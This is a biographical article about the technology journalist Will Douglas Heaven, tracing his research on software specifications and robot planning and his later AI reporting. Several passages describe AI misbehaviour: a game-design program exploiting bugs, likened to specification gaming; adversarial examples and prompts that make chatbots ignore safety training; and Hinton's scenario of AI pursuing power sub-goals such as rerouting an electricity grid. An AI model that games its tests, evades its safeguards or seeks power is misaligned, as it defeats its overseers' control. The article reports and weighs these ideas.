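# Will Douglas Heaven: from software research to AI editor at MIT Technology Review

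## Research on software and robots, to 2013

Will Douglas Heaven is a London-based technology journalist and the senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, a magazine and website owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The masthead of its January/February issue lists him in that post (MIT Technology Review, 2026). He came to journalism from computer science, in which he holds a doctorate. Papers published under the name William Heaven between 2004 and 2013 are almost certainly his.

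Heaven moved into journalism in about 2012. SXSW London's *Will Douglas Heaven* (2025), a speaker biography from a technology and culture festival, credits him with 13 years as a technology journalist, and the festival's 2026 biography credits him with 14. He was chief technology editor at New Scientist, a British science weekly, and founding editor of Future Now, a BBC website about technology and geopolitics. He has covered AI for MIT Technology Review since 2020.

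In *Our mission*, MIT Technology Review's editors attribute the magazine's authority partly to its tie to MIT and partly to their own "deep technical knowledge". In the magazine's *Will Douglas Heaven*, Heaven describes his beat as new research, emerging trends and the people behind them. Much of it concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. He also writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

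### Degrees, thesis and a question of identity

Heaven has a master's degree in philosophy from University College London (UCL) and a PhD in computer science from Imperial College London. The library record for the thesis, *Object-Oriented Specification* (2008), lists the author as William John Douglas Heaven. Heaven begins the abstract by saying that formal techniques help people write correct software, but require so much expertise that few practitioners adopt them.

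It is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that the journalist wrote the thesis and the papers. None of his biographies mentions the thesis or any research paper, and the *William Heaven* entry in dblp, a widely used computer science bibliography, doesn't mention journalism. But the name on the thesis contains the journalist's, and the college and degree match. Several of the papers are about robots, and the journalist writes in his biography that he knows what it is like to work with them. The UCL evidence is weaker, since his degree there was in philosophy and the UCL papers came from the computer science department.

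The thesis and the papers, at least, clearly share an author. A 2008 paper on specification errors cites a PhD thesis with the same title, by "W Heaven", for details of the software. The citation dates the thesis to 2007, a year earlier than the library record.

The oldest paper in the dblp list, *A UML profile to support requirements engineering with KAOS* (2004), already touches on the complaint made in the thesis. KAOS is a method for working out what a piece of software must do from the goals behind it. Heaven and Finkelstein represented it in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. They hoped the specialist method would be more useful in a notation that other engineers already knew.

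### Specifications that pass because they are wrong

A formal specification describes in logic what a program must do, and a tool can check it for errors. Heaven worked with Alessandra Russo, a computer scientist at Imperial, on a problem with this checking. The tool sometimes reports no errors *because* part of the specification contradicts itself.

The trap arises because, in logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P holds and Q does not. If P contradicts itself, it never holds, so the statement can never be false and a checker will pass it whatever Q is.

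Heaven and Russo (2008), in *Using Analysis Patterns to Uncover Specification Errors*, demonstrate this with a queue. A class called Queue, in the programming language Java, has a method insert() that adds an entry. The method has a postcondition, meaning a statement that must be true once the method has run. This one has two parts:

- If insert() returns "true", the queue contains the new entry.
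- The list of entries is the old list plus the new entry, with nothing else changed.

A programmer later writes BoundedQueue, a version with a maximum length. It inherits everything above and adds a method size(), which returns the number of entries. It also adds a postcondition to insert(), requiring the size afterwards to be *less than* the number of entries before and no greater than the maximum.

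After an insertion into a queue of 3 entries, the inherited rule requires it to hold 4 and the new rule requires it to hold fewer than 3, so no queue can satisfy both.

Heaven and Russo checked whether BoundedQueue can replace Queue everywhere without any observable difference in the program's behavior. In logic, this is the implication that if BoundedQueue's postcondition for insert() holds, then Queue's postcondition holds as well. They used the Alloy Analyzer, a tool that searches for values that make a formula true, and it found the implication valid, meaning true in every case. But BoundedQueue's postcondition can never be true, so this result is no evidence that the specification is sound.

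The check passed for a second reason, which Heaven and Russo do not point out. Because BoundedQueue inherits Queue's postcondition, the implication has the form "if A and B, then A", which is true for any B. The tool would have returned "valid" for a good new rule too. I don't think this hurts the example.

 If anything it sharpens the point, because the top-level answer carries no information about the new rule.

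Their remedy is to keep asking questions below the top level. One query checks whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes it true. A second query checks whether the formula's negation is satisfiable. If the negation is unsatisfiable, the formula is valid, or always true. If the formula and its negation are both satisfiable, the formula is contingent, meaning that it is true in some states and false in others. An elementary rule in a specification should be contingent, since a rule that is always true excludes nothing and a rule that is never true is impossible to meet.

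Heaven and Russo add three values for incomplete knowledge (satisfiable, not valid, not known) and keep the results in a table so that the tool can combine them. For instance, a formula that is satisfiable and not valid must be contingent. Their earlier version of the method, from 2005, used only "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable".

The "patterns" of the title are decision diagrams that fix which query comes next. There is one for each logical connective (not, and, or, if-then) and one for formulas with no connective. On BoundedQueue the analysis goes like this:

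1. The implication is satisfiable and its negation is not, so the implication is valid. The tool now examines its two halves.
2. The "if" half turns out to be unsatisfiable. The tool warns the user that the implication is valid on account of a contradiction.
3. The negation of the "then" half is satisfiable, so that half is not trivially true.
4. The tool pauses for the user's go-ahead, then tries combinations of the statements in the "if" half. It finds that the rule about adding an entry clashes with the rule about size.
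5. It follows both rules into the definitions of size() and add() and arrives at three statements that cannot all hold. The number of entries is greater than before, size() equals the number of entries, and size() is less than the number before.

For the queue of 3, that means a size of 4 that is also below 3. A person can now spot the cause, which is a "<" where the programmer meant to type ">". (Even the corrected rule fails for a queue that is already full, where an insertion leaves the size unchanged. Heaven and Russo mention full queues but leave the details out.)

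This is one worked example on a prototype that reads only Loy, a small language that is roughly a subset of a specification language for Java. The method could also require too much computation. To find a clash among several statements, the tool may have to try every combination of them, and ten statements have 1,023 combinations. Heaven and Russo reply that the tool does this only when there is a contradiction to find. They left a test on industrial-scale specifications to future work, so it remained unclear how often the method would catch errors in practice.

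### Robots that rebuild their own software

Heaven was also working on robots in the same years, with Daniel Sykes, Jeff Magee and Jeff Kramer at Imperial. The Systems Engineering for Autonomous Systems Defence Technology Centre, a research centre that the UK Ministry of Defence had established, funded the work. Sykes lists on his academic home page, *Daniel Sykes*, three papers on drone software for the centre's conferences between 2007 and 2009, all with Heaven as first author.

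Heaven and his colleagues studied what a robot should do when something breaks and no programmer is within reach. Earlier researchers had mostly written the repairs in advance. In *Plan-Directed Architectural Change For Autonomous Systems*, Sykes, Heaven and colleagues (2007) argue that the number of repairs soon becomes unmanageable. If *m* components can change and each has *n* alternatives, the worst case is *n*<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 repairs. Five components with three alternatives each would need up to 242.

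Their alternative starts from a reactive plan, a set of rules giving a robot an action for every state from which it can still reach its goal. Mathematically it is a partial map from states to actions,

P : S → A,

The map from states to actions is "partial" because it has no entry for states from which the goal can't be reached. An ordinary plan is a fixed sequence of steps, and it fails as soon as one step has an unexpected result. With a reactive plan, the robot works out what state it is in, looks up the action for that state, performs it, and then checks its state again. It can continue after an unexpected result as long as the map includes the new state.

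Their example is a rover that must fetch an object from location 1 and bring it to location 2. If the rover is at location 1 with the object and has power, the rule is to move to location 2. If it is there with the object but has no power, the rule is to replenish the battery. A user describes the possible states, the actions and their effects, and states the goal in a logic that can express "at some future point". A planning program then computes the map of rules from this description, picking the shortest route where there are several.

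The weakness of this approach is that the number of states grows quickly. Four yes-or-no facts about the rover and the object make 16 states, and each further fact doubles the number. The group therefore split large tasks into a hierarchy. An action such as "replenish the battery" can stand for a whole subplan, which the planner works out only when the robot reaches that action. A robot can also get stuck in a loop, so a timeout triggers a request for a new plan.

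A program called the architecture manager then selects the software to carry out the plan. It finds components that can perform each action and adds any others that those components need. To fetch an object, the rover needs a controller, which needs motors, sensors, a gripper and a satellite location service. When the battery runs too low to drive the motors, the subplan requires a rescue beacon, so the manager adds the beacon and keeps the location service and transmitter. If the satellite then drops below the horizon, the manager can replace the location service with one that compares sensor readings with an internal map. This doesn't require a new plan, because the beacon can use a location from any source.

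Sykes and colleagues ran several such tasks on small wheeled Koala robots, but they report no measurements of the robots' performance. When an unforeseen fault occurred, the manager could request a new plan that avoided the failed component's actions. Because planning takes computation, the group saw a trade-off between replanning and swapping in another component that does the same job. They did not resolve how to make a swap safe while the robot is running. A motor controller, for instance, has to halt its motors before the manager removes it. dblp lists three more papers by the same four researchers between 2008 and 2010, starting with *From Goals to Components*.

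All this work used a kind of AI that predates the LLM boom. The planner searches a hand-written model of the world and does not learn from data. None of the papers dblp lists is about neural networks, the technology behind LLMs.

### Choosing between designs, and goals that software cannot meet

Heaven's last two papers came from UCL, where he worked with Emmanuel Letier on requirements engineering, which involves deciding what a system should do before anyone builds it. Heaven and Letier (2011), *Simulating and optimising design decisions in quantitative goal models*, addressed how to choose between many possible designs when the goals conflict. A quantitative goal model describes how each design affects measurable targets. Heaven and Letier wrote software that simulated such a model to estimate how far a given design meets each target, then searched the designs for good trade-offs. According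 to *Towards Multi-objective Optimisation of Quantitative Goal Models*, a 2020 paper by other researchers, the search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the better candidates. Heaven and Letier tried their techniques on a model of an ambulance service, a well-known case in the field. They described the result as a first step in a task that had no dedicated software at the time.

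Heaven returned to logic in *Requirements Modelling by Synthesis of Deontic Input-Output Automata* (Letier and Heaven, 2013), which automated the step from a set of goals to a specification of the machine that should achieve them. An input-output automaton models a system as a set of states, with moves between them that either the system or its surroundings can make. Letier and Heaven added a record of which moves the machine is permitted to make and which it is obliged to make, hence the term "deontic". They argued that existing methods for synthesising input-output automata were inadequate for modelling requirements.

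Their method can also identify unrealizable goals, which no machine could guarantee in the given surroundings. For example, dispatch software with no control over traffic cannot guarantee that an ambulance arrives within eight minutes. An engineer who learns this at the modelling stage can weaken the goal or change the design before anyone writes the program. Letier and Heaven's paper appeared at a software engineering conference in San Francisco in May 2013. By then, according to the festival, Heaven had been a journalist for about a year.

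## Technology journalism at New Scientist and the BBC, about 2012 to 2020

Heaven almost certainly wrote his early journalism under the name Douglas Heaven. A journalist of that name wrote about AI for New Scientist and edited its book on the subject, and Will Douglas Heaven was the magazine's chief technology editor.

His last research paper came out after he had become a journalist, but he may have finished the research before then, since papers often appear long after the work behind them. He probably went from New Scientist to the BBC, because his MIT Technology Review biography lists the BBC job first and biographies usually start with the most recent job.

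SXSW London calls Future Now a BBC "vertical", a trade term for a site or section devoted to one subject. Heaven's biographies include no dates for the site and list no articles that he wrote or commissioned for it. His work for New Scientist and the science journal Nature is easier to trace.

### A program that designed video games

An early example, probably from December 2012, is *An AI that cannibalizes code to create its own video games*, a short piece for New Scientist's blog that the website io9 republished. It describes Angelina, a program that Michael Cook had built at Imperial College London, where Heaven took his doctorate. Angelina had just made the game A Puzzling Present. The player helps Santa Claus collect gifts in 30 Christmas-themed lands, according to Imperial's *AI computer program develops free downloadable game for Christmas*.

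Earlier versions of Angelina combined rules that Cook supplied. Cook told Heaven that he had never been happy with this, because he was handing the program the pieces of the jigsaw. The new version used reflection, a technique that lets software inspect and change its own code. Cook started with a level that no player could finish, such as one with a wall between the start and the exit. Angelina then made a change, tested the level, and repeated both steps until the level could be finished. This process produced reversed gravity, high jumps and teleportation.

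Angelina also used Cook's mistakes. An error in the game code let a player teleport inside a wall and still jump, and the program used this to devise a way to climb vertical walls by repeatedly teleporting and jumping. It also found code that could make the player bouncy, which Cook hadn't known about.

Heaven called the use of bugs cunning, and Cook took it as a reason to want a system that was independent of him. AI safety researchers would now see this as close to specification gaming, where a system meets the stated test in a way its designer did not intend. The test here was whether a player could finish the level, and using a bug satisfied it as well as a clever idea did. In a game the result is a nice surprise. Heaven had spent years on the related problem of specifications that pass a check for the wrong reason, though he didn't draw the connection in the article.

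Cook is the only person Heaven quotes, so the case for Angelina's originality comes entirely from its creator. The program also had limited independence, since Cook still supplied the unsolvable level and the code it searched for ideas. He saw it more as a collaborator for designers than a replacement. It might, for instance, warn them that a level was too hard and suggest alternatives.

Angelina had made eight games when Imperial announced A Puzzling Present, and the project continued. By 2017, when MIT Technology Review published *AI Is Dreaming Up New Kinds of Video Games*, Angelina had made hundreds, and a New York gallery had shown its work.

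### *Machines That Think*

Heaven edited *Machines that think* (2017), an introduction to AI in New Scientist's Instant Expert series. Six academics contributed to it, so its opinions are not necessarily his. The book starts with how machines learn, then covers driverless cars, AI doctors, killer robots, art and storytelling. The last two of its eight chapters are on the risks of AI and on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

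A good part of the book is about why one approach to AI gave way to another. Neil Richardson describes the argument in *Machines that Think*, his review for the education news site FE News. Early researchers represented ideas as symbols and manipulated them with the rules of logic. This worked for a task such as payroll, where people can write down how hours, rates of pay and tax fit together, but it suited the messy real world badly. The newer approach applies statistics to huge amounts of data. For example, a shop's software might predict what a new customer will spend from their age and location, without anyone writing a rule that connects the three.

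Even experts can't say exactly how a system built with the newer approach reaches its answers, although it is made from what the book calls "simple statistical tricks". Users have to be content that it works. In Heaven's own research, an engineer could trace a faulty specification to a single mistyped "<". Faults in a system that learned its behaviour from data usually can't be traced this way. The book mentions that researchers at Imperial were linking symbolic AI to neural networks to try to get the advantages of both. Heaven later returned to the problem of unexplained systems in his reporting on LLMs.

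The book seems to have been sceptical about existential risk. Its seventh chapter is subtitled "why fears of an apocalypse are overblown". According to Richardson, the closing paragraphs call for a reality check and treat extinction by a superintelligence as one of several "esoteric possibilities". The book also compares hype about AI with hype about the early web. Hachette UK advertised *Machines that Think* (2017) more excitably, first stating that machines will one day exceed human brain power and then asking whether an "AI-pocalypse" or a kind of utopia is near.

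Despite this scepticism, the book does not dismiss superintelligence and devotes its last chapter to it. The book also distinguishes narrow AI, which is good at one specific task, from general AI, which is close to what Heaven now covers as AGI. The glossary gives driving a car as an example of narrow AI. Richardson objects that the best driving may need general AI, since a driver has to cope with careless motorists, bad weather and other people's mistakes. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several cities without general AI, which supports the glossary's classification, though their makers choose the areas where they operate.

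The book went on sale in October 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, and none of its chapter titles refers to large language models.

### Two features for Nature

Heaven's feature *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool* appeared in Nature in October 2019. Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers of simple connected units, and the feature is about researchers' efforts to fix these networks' flaws. The best-known flaw is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misreads it.

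For a picture, the idea can be put like this. Let *x* be the list of pixel values, *f*(*x*) the label that the model gives the picture, and *δ* a change to the pixels. An attacker looks for a *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with |*δ*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

The limit *ε* is small enough that a person would give both pictures the same label.

One common explanation for why changes too small to notice can matter is that a picture has many pixels, and an attacker can make all the changes push in the same direction. A very simple model might multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. If the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by *ε* and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by *ε*, the total rises by *ε* times the sum of the weights' sizes. With 100,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and an *ε* of 0.01 (a hundredth of the range from black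 to white), the total rises by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.03. This is why a model can cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against an attacker. Deep networks are more complicated, but many behave similarly enough over small changes for the attack to work.

Attackers don't need access to the pixels either. *Hidden Messages Fool AI*, in Communications of the ACM, describes tests in which researchers showed that autonomous vehicles could be made to ignore stop signs. One way to attack a sign is to put stickers on it. A person can see the stickers but still reads the sign correctly, so the change is small in a different sense from the formula's.

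It is less clear what the weakness reveals about neural networks. The models may be responding to patterns that help them classify pictures but that people don't notice, or the errors may be by-products of how the networks process their input. Researchers have also altered pictures in ways that mislead people who see them only briefly, so people may share the weakness. As of 2025 there was no general fix, and attackers could also write prompts that made chatbots ignore their safety training.

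Heaven's second feature, *Why faces don't always tell the truth about feelings*, came out in February 2020. Nature filed it under computer science as well as psychology and society. The subject matters for computing because some companies sell software that is supposed to read emotions from faces. If people also smile when they are unhappy, a program could identify every smile correctly and still be wrong about who is happy. More training pictures would not solve that problem, because the face doesn't contain the information needed to tell the difference.

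## AI reporting at MIT Technology Review, 2020 to 2023

Heaven was writing about AI for MIT Technology Review by July 2020, five months after his second feature for Nature. A staff list, probably from the end of that year, names him as the magazine's senior editor for AI. The job involves a lot of reporting as well as editing. By April 2024 the magazine had published 165 posts under his name, or three or four a month.

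Karen Hao, the senior reporter for AI on the same list, had joined in 2018. She wrote the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, The Algorithm, co-produced a podcast and investigated how technology companies used AI. In March 2021, she reported that Facebook's drive for user engagement had hampered its teams' work against misinformation. Heaven wrote more about what AI systems could do and how their abilities could be judged. They were colleagues until Hao left for The Wall Street Journal in March 2022.

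### GPT-3 and the question of AGI

OpenAI described GPT-3, an LLM, in a paper in May 2020 and opened it to selected outside users that July. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), up from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 a year earlier. In *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, Heaven collected examples of what the first users made with it. The artist Mario Klingemann gave it a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got back a pastiche of Jerome about Twitter. The web developer Sharif Shameem used it to write code for web pages from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon".

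Heaven called GPT-3 a huge leap forward, but attributed its output to excellent engineering rather than intelligence. Its mistakes showed a total lack of common sense, and even its successes read to him like cut-and-paste jobs. He compared it to a scrapbook of internet snippets glued together on demand. He also warned that it still produced racist and sexist text. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, said the hype was "way too much".

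Heaven had better evidence that the model was a leap forward than that it was mindless. Anyone could read the examples that users posted, although these were presumably their best ones. His comparison of the model to a scrapbook was a guess about how it worked inside, and he acknowledged in the same article that this was unclear. He also didn't say what a model would have to do to count as intelligent. LLMs have since solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, and those solutions couldn't have been in a scrapbook of existing text.

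Three months later, Heaven (2020) asked in *Artificial general intelligence* whether AGI was near and whether it made sense to try to build it. One reader, writing in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, concluded from the feature that the answer to the first question was "not even close". The reader credited the term AGI to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whose ideas Heaven used to explain what was missing for AGI.

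A passage in Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial general intelligence* (2020) distinguishes "one-algorithm" from "one-brain" systems. A one-algorithm system uses the same learning method for many tasks but needs separate training for each, so a program that has mastered chess has to start again to learn Go. A one-brain system would do all the tasks using what it had already learned, as a person does. Heaven counted the move from one-algorithm to one-brain systems among the biggest open challenges in AI.

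He thought that even a one-brain system would be only a better general-purpose tool, not a true intelligence. But researchers agreed that AI needed to become more general, whether or not they were aiming for AGI, which makes the question of whether to pursue AGI somewhat less contentious. Researchers have since made much of that progress, and a single LLM can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions without separate training for each. Heaven returned to AGI in a 2025 essay.

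### Why covid tools looked better than they were

In *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021), Heaven reported on AI that researchers had rushed to build for hospitals. The article relies mainly on two reviews.

Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University, and her colleagues examined 232 algorithms for diagnosing patients or predicting how ill they would become. They judged none fit for clinical use and only two promising enough for further testing. Derek Driggs, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues examined 415 deep-learning tools that used chest x-rays and other scans, and also found none fit for clinical use. Some tools may appear in both reviews, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

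Both teams found the same basic errors again and again. Several of these made a tool look more accurate than it was:

- **Repeated scans.** Researchers spliced data sets together from several sources, and the same scan could end up in both the training data and the test data. Suppose a model is right about 70% of new scans and all the scans it has seen before. If 30% of the test scans are repeats, its score is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 100 = 79%.
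- **Children.** Many teams unwittingly used scans of children as their examples of patients without covid. Their models learned to tell children from adults.
- **Position.** Driggs's own group used a mixture of scans of people standing up and lying down. Those lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict risk from a patient's position.
- **Fonts.** Some models picked up on the typeface that a hospital used for its labels, because certain hospitals had more serious cases.
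- **Doctors' opinions.** Many scans carried a label based on what one radiologist thought. A model that learns to agree with that radiologist also learns the radiologist's mistakes, and the test counts those mistakes as correct answers. Driggs recommended using the result of a PCR test instead.

Testing on more scans from the same source would not expose most of these errors, because the shortcut works on those scans too. Heaven had encountered a version of this problem in his own research on faulty specifications.

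The article's headline ends "None of them helped", which is a stronger claim than the two reviews support. They do support the conclusion that doctors had no good reason to trust any of the tools. The reviewers judged how researchers had built and tested them, but did not track what happened to patients. Hospitals had already used a few of the tools, but Wynants couldn't establish which ones or how. Some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies that sold the tools. She feared that tools had harmed patients, though she had no measurements of this.

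Driggs thought working more closely with clinicians and sharing models could solve about half of the problems. Wynants wanted researchers to test existing models before building new ones. Heaven found official plans for sharing data in future emergencies "a little vague". US regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI tools for medical imaging, but clearance alone doesn't show that a tool improves patients' health.

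### Galactica and the trouble with exam scores

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, an LLM for scientists. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents, and Meta promoted the model as a way to summarise papers, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Heaven reported on the withdrawal in *Why Meta's latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022).

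Scientists quickly found that Galactica invented papers and sometimes credited them to real people. It wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about protein complexes. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, considered it dangerous because its wrong answers sounded authoritative. Someone who consults the model on an unfamiliar subject may have no way to notice errors that an expert can spot.

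The reason lies in what an LLM calculates. It gives a sequence of words *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*n*</sub> the probability

P(*w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*n*</sub>) = P(*w*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*w*<sub>2</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*w*<sub>*n*</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*n*−1</sub>),

where each factor is the chance of a word given the words before it. Nothing in this formula stands for truth. A reference with a real author, a familiar journal and a sensible title is likely text even if the paper doesn't exist. Training on accurate documents makes true statements more likely, but it also makes convincing imitations of them more likely.

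Heaven called it reckless and irresponsible to suggest that text from language models such as Meta's Galactica would always be trustworthy, and he blamed the industry as well as Meta. The Meta team had written that language models can "potentially" store, combine and reason about information, and Heaven took that word as an admission that they could not do so yet. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, kept defending Galactica and complained that people had misused it.

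OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) points out. ChatGPT also made things up, but it became popular anyway. Heaven had identified a real flaw, but people still used LLMs to look things up, as Meta's team had predicted. Galactica may have been received worse partly because Meta presented it as a tool for science, where invented references are especially harmful. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, though they still make mistakes.

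In *Large language models aren't people*, published in August, Heaven (2023) reported that a high score on a human exam may show only that a model has seen the questions. GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, but none of ten later ones. Small changes to a question could also turn a right answer into a wrong one, and some researchers wanted controlled experiments like those that psychologists run on animals and infants. Later models do much better on new problems, but Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) still argue in *Position* that AI needs its own tests.

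### Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI without involving the company. Heaven interviewed him for the magazine and then spoke with him on stage at EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference, in the same week.

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, Hinton had believed for years that neural networks were inferior to brains, but the newest LLMs changed his mind. They had far fewer connections than a brain yet far more general knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that their way of learning might be better. Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people, a remark that also appears in AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google,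 Fearing a Coming Dystopia*.

Hinton argued that AI could become dangerous through ordinary planning. To carry out a task, a system may set itself sub-goals, or interim steps, and some of these, such as getting more energy, are useful for almost any task. A system much more intelligent than people might pursue them in ways people could not stop. His example was robots that reroute the electricity grid to give themselves more power. Experimental programs such as AutoGPT were already linking chatbots to other software to carry out simple chains of tasks.

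At the conference Hinton added that digital intelligences don't die with their hardware, since another machine can run the same instructions. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, reported him saying that they might keep people around for a while to run the power stations. He had no simple solution to offer.

LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told the magazine that intelligent machines would bring "a new renaissance for humanity". He rejected the idea that machines would dominate people simply because they were smarter. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence brings a desire for power, but Hinton's argument requires only that a system has a goal and can work out that power would help achieve it. They disagree about whether engineers can reliably limit the sub-goals a system adopts. Neither had much evidence in 2023, when programs like AutoGPT were clumsy.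 AI agents that carry out long chains of steps are now ordinary products, so researchers can study the question directly.

### How existential risk became a prominent idea

In June 2023 Melissa Heikkilä, who by then wrote the newsletter The Algorithm, remarked that public discussion of AI had moved from funny sea shanties to human extinction in six months. Her newsletter *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (Heikkilä, 2023) introduced an article in which Heaven tried to explain the change. The blogger Jonathan Low reposted much of it as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme* (Low, 2023).

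The occasion was a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation in San Francisco. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Heaven that CAIS had chosen the word "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean different things to different people.

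Heaven takes the basic argument from a 2017 paper by the philosopher Karina Vold, who also signed the statement. It has three premises:

1. People may build a machine that can outsmart all other intelligences.
2. They may be unable to control it.
3. It may do things that they don't want.

As bare possibilities these prove little, since three things can each be possible without being possible together. Probabilities make the argument clearer. If A, B and C stand for the three events, then

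P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

If none of the factors is zero, the result isn't zero either, but it could be one in three or one in a million. Extinction also requires another step, because most of the things people don't want a machine to do would not kill everyone. The argument is a reason to estimate the risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Vold accepts that arguments about unprecedented events have to be theoretical, and that guesses about their timing are subjective.

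Heaven quotes six critics of the alarm. LeCun called it "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, thought the debate was an absurd use of time. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence for existential risk than in 1950. Jenna Burrell of Data and Society, which studies the social effects of technology, thought talk of existential risk overlooked harm AI was already doing, and suspected that companies preferred such talk to real regulation. François Chollet, then at Google, said fear is useful to anyone who wants their work to seem powerful. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, worried about a narrow focus on security and safety.

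On the other side, Heaven quotes Hendrycks and Vold and summarises the views of Hinton and of the Berkeley AI researchers Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch. Several of them thought that disaster did not require superintelligence. Hendrycks worried about a broken system, rather than an all-powerful one, that might reach its goal in a way nobody had anticipated. Russell and Critch's scenarios range from a chatbot that persuades millions of people to leave college to superweapons that states build with AI.

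In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he told Heaven that he was keeping an open mind but still struggled to see how AI could lead to extinction.

Heaven's view is closer to the critics'. He writes that the feared futures "rest on a string of what-ifs", and that there is reason to be cynical about the motives behind the warnings. His main concern is that budgets and attention are limited, so lesser harms such as discriminatory hiring may go unaddressed. His wording also favours the critics, since he calls CAIS "agenda-pushing" but not AI Now or Data and Society, which have agendas too. He prints no answer from Hendrycks or any other signatory to the charge that the warnings are good for business.

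That charge fits the heads of AI companies better than it fits Hinton, who had just given up his job at one, or Russell, who worked at a university. A company can also profit from a claim that is true. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) now gives the critics a better example. OpenAI had published an alarming story about a test of GPT-4 without mentioning the prompts and interventions from the people running it, and others repeated the story. This is a good reason to distrust companies' anecdotes, but it has little bearing on Vold's argument, which doesn't depend on any.

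In *Letter to Editor* (2023), a reader of Heaven's article about exams addressed the lack of evidence. The reader agreed that LLMs lacked basic human abilities and that nobody knew how they worked, but thought these facts were grounds for concern because the models were improving and people had been bad at predicting what they would do next. Not knowing how a system works is indeed a poor basis for confidence in either direction. In 2024 the same reader praised a later article by Heaven about how little anyone understands LLMs.

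Heaven gives no evidence that concern about extinction had drawn money or regulation away from other harms. Hendrycks told him that many of the signatories also worried about other risks. Still, AI ethics and AI safety researchers got on badly. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson saying that they "despise each other".

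Heaven is more convincing on why the idea spread when it did. Successes in deep learning had set off similar warnings in the 2010s, but mostly from celebrities such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who were not AI researchers. This time the warnings came from people who had built the technology, and ChatGPT had let the public try it. He wrote that the Overton window, the range of opinions people treat as respectable, had shifted, and it has shifted further since. When a post by Jacob Coxon about the danger of AI passed 100 million views within days in September 2026, Fortune (2026) attributed this to the post's reach and the political climate more than to any new argument.

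Heaven's next major interview on the subject, in October 2023, was with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. Sutskever's new priority was to stop a future superintelligence from going rogue, and he thought that ChatGPT might just be conscious. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears* includes a passage in which Heaven calls much of this wild, but less wild than it would have sounded a year or two earlier. Three weeks later, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman with Sutskever's support. The next day, Fortune (2023) drew on Heaven's interview to explain Sutskever's beliefs. Altman returned within days. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

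## AI reporting, newsletters and events, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Heaven turned from what LLMs could do to why they could do it. His March article *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* opens with an accident at OpenAI, where Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards were trying to find out how many example sums a language model must see before it can add any two numbers.

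1. They trained models on example sums. The models memorised those sums and failed on new ones.
2. By mistake, they left some of the experiments running for days instead of hours, so the models went through the same examples over and over.
3. When they came back, they found that a model had learned to add.

Burda, Edwards and their colleagues called it grokking when a model seems unable to learn a task and then suddenly can do it. Hattie Zhou, an AI researcher who was not involved in the work, asked how anyone could be confident that a model had stopped learning, since perhaps nobody had trained it for long enough.

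The article's other main puzzle concerns model size. Training a model is like drawing a curve through dots on a chart. A curve with enough parameters can pass through every dot, but it may wiggle so much between them that it predicts new dots badly. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they long expected a model's errors on new data to fall and then rise as the model grew. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues found that the errors of some models fell, rose and then fell again.

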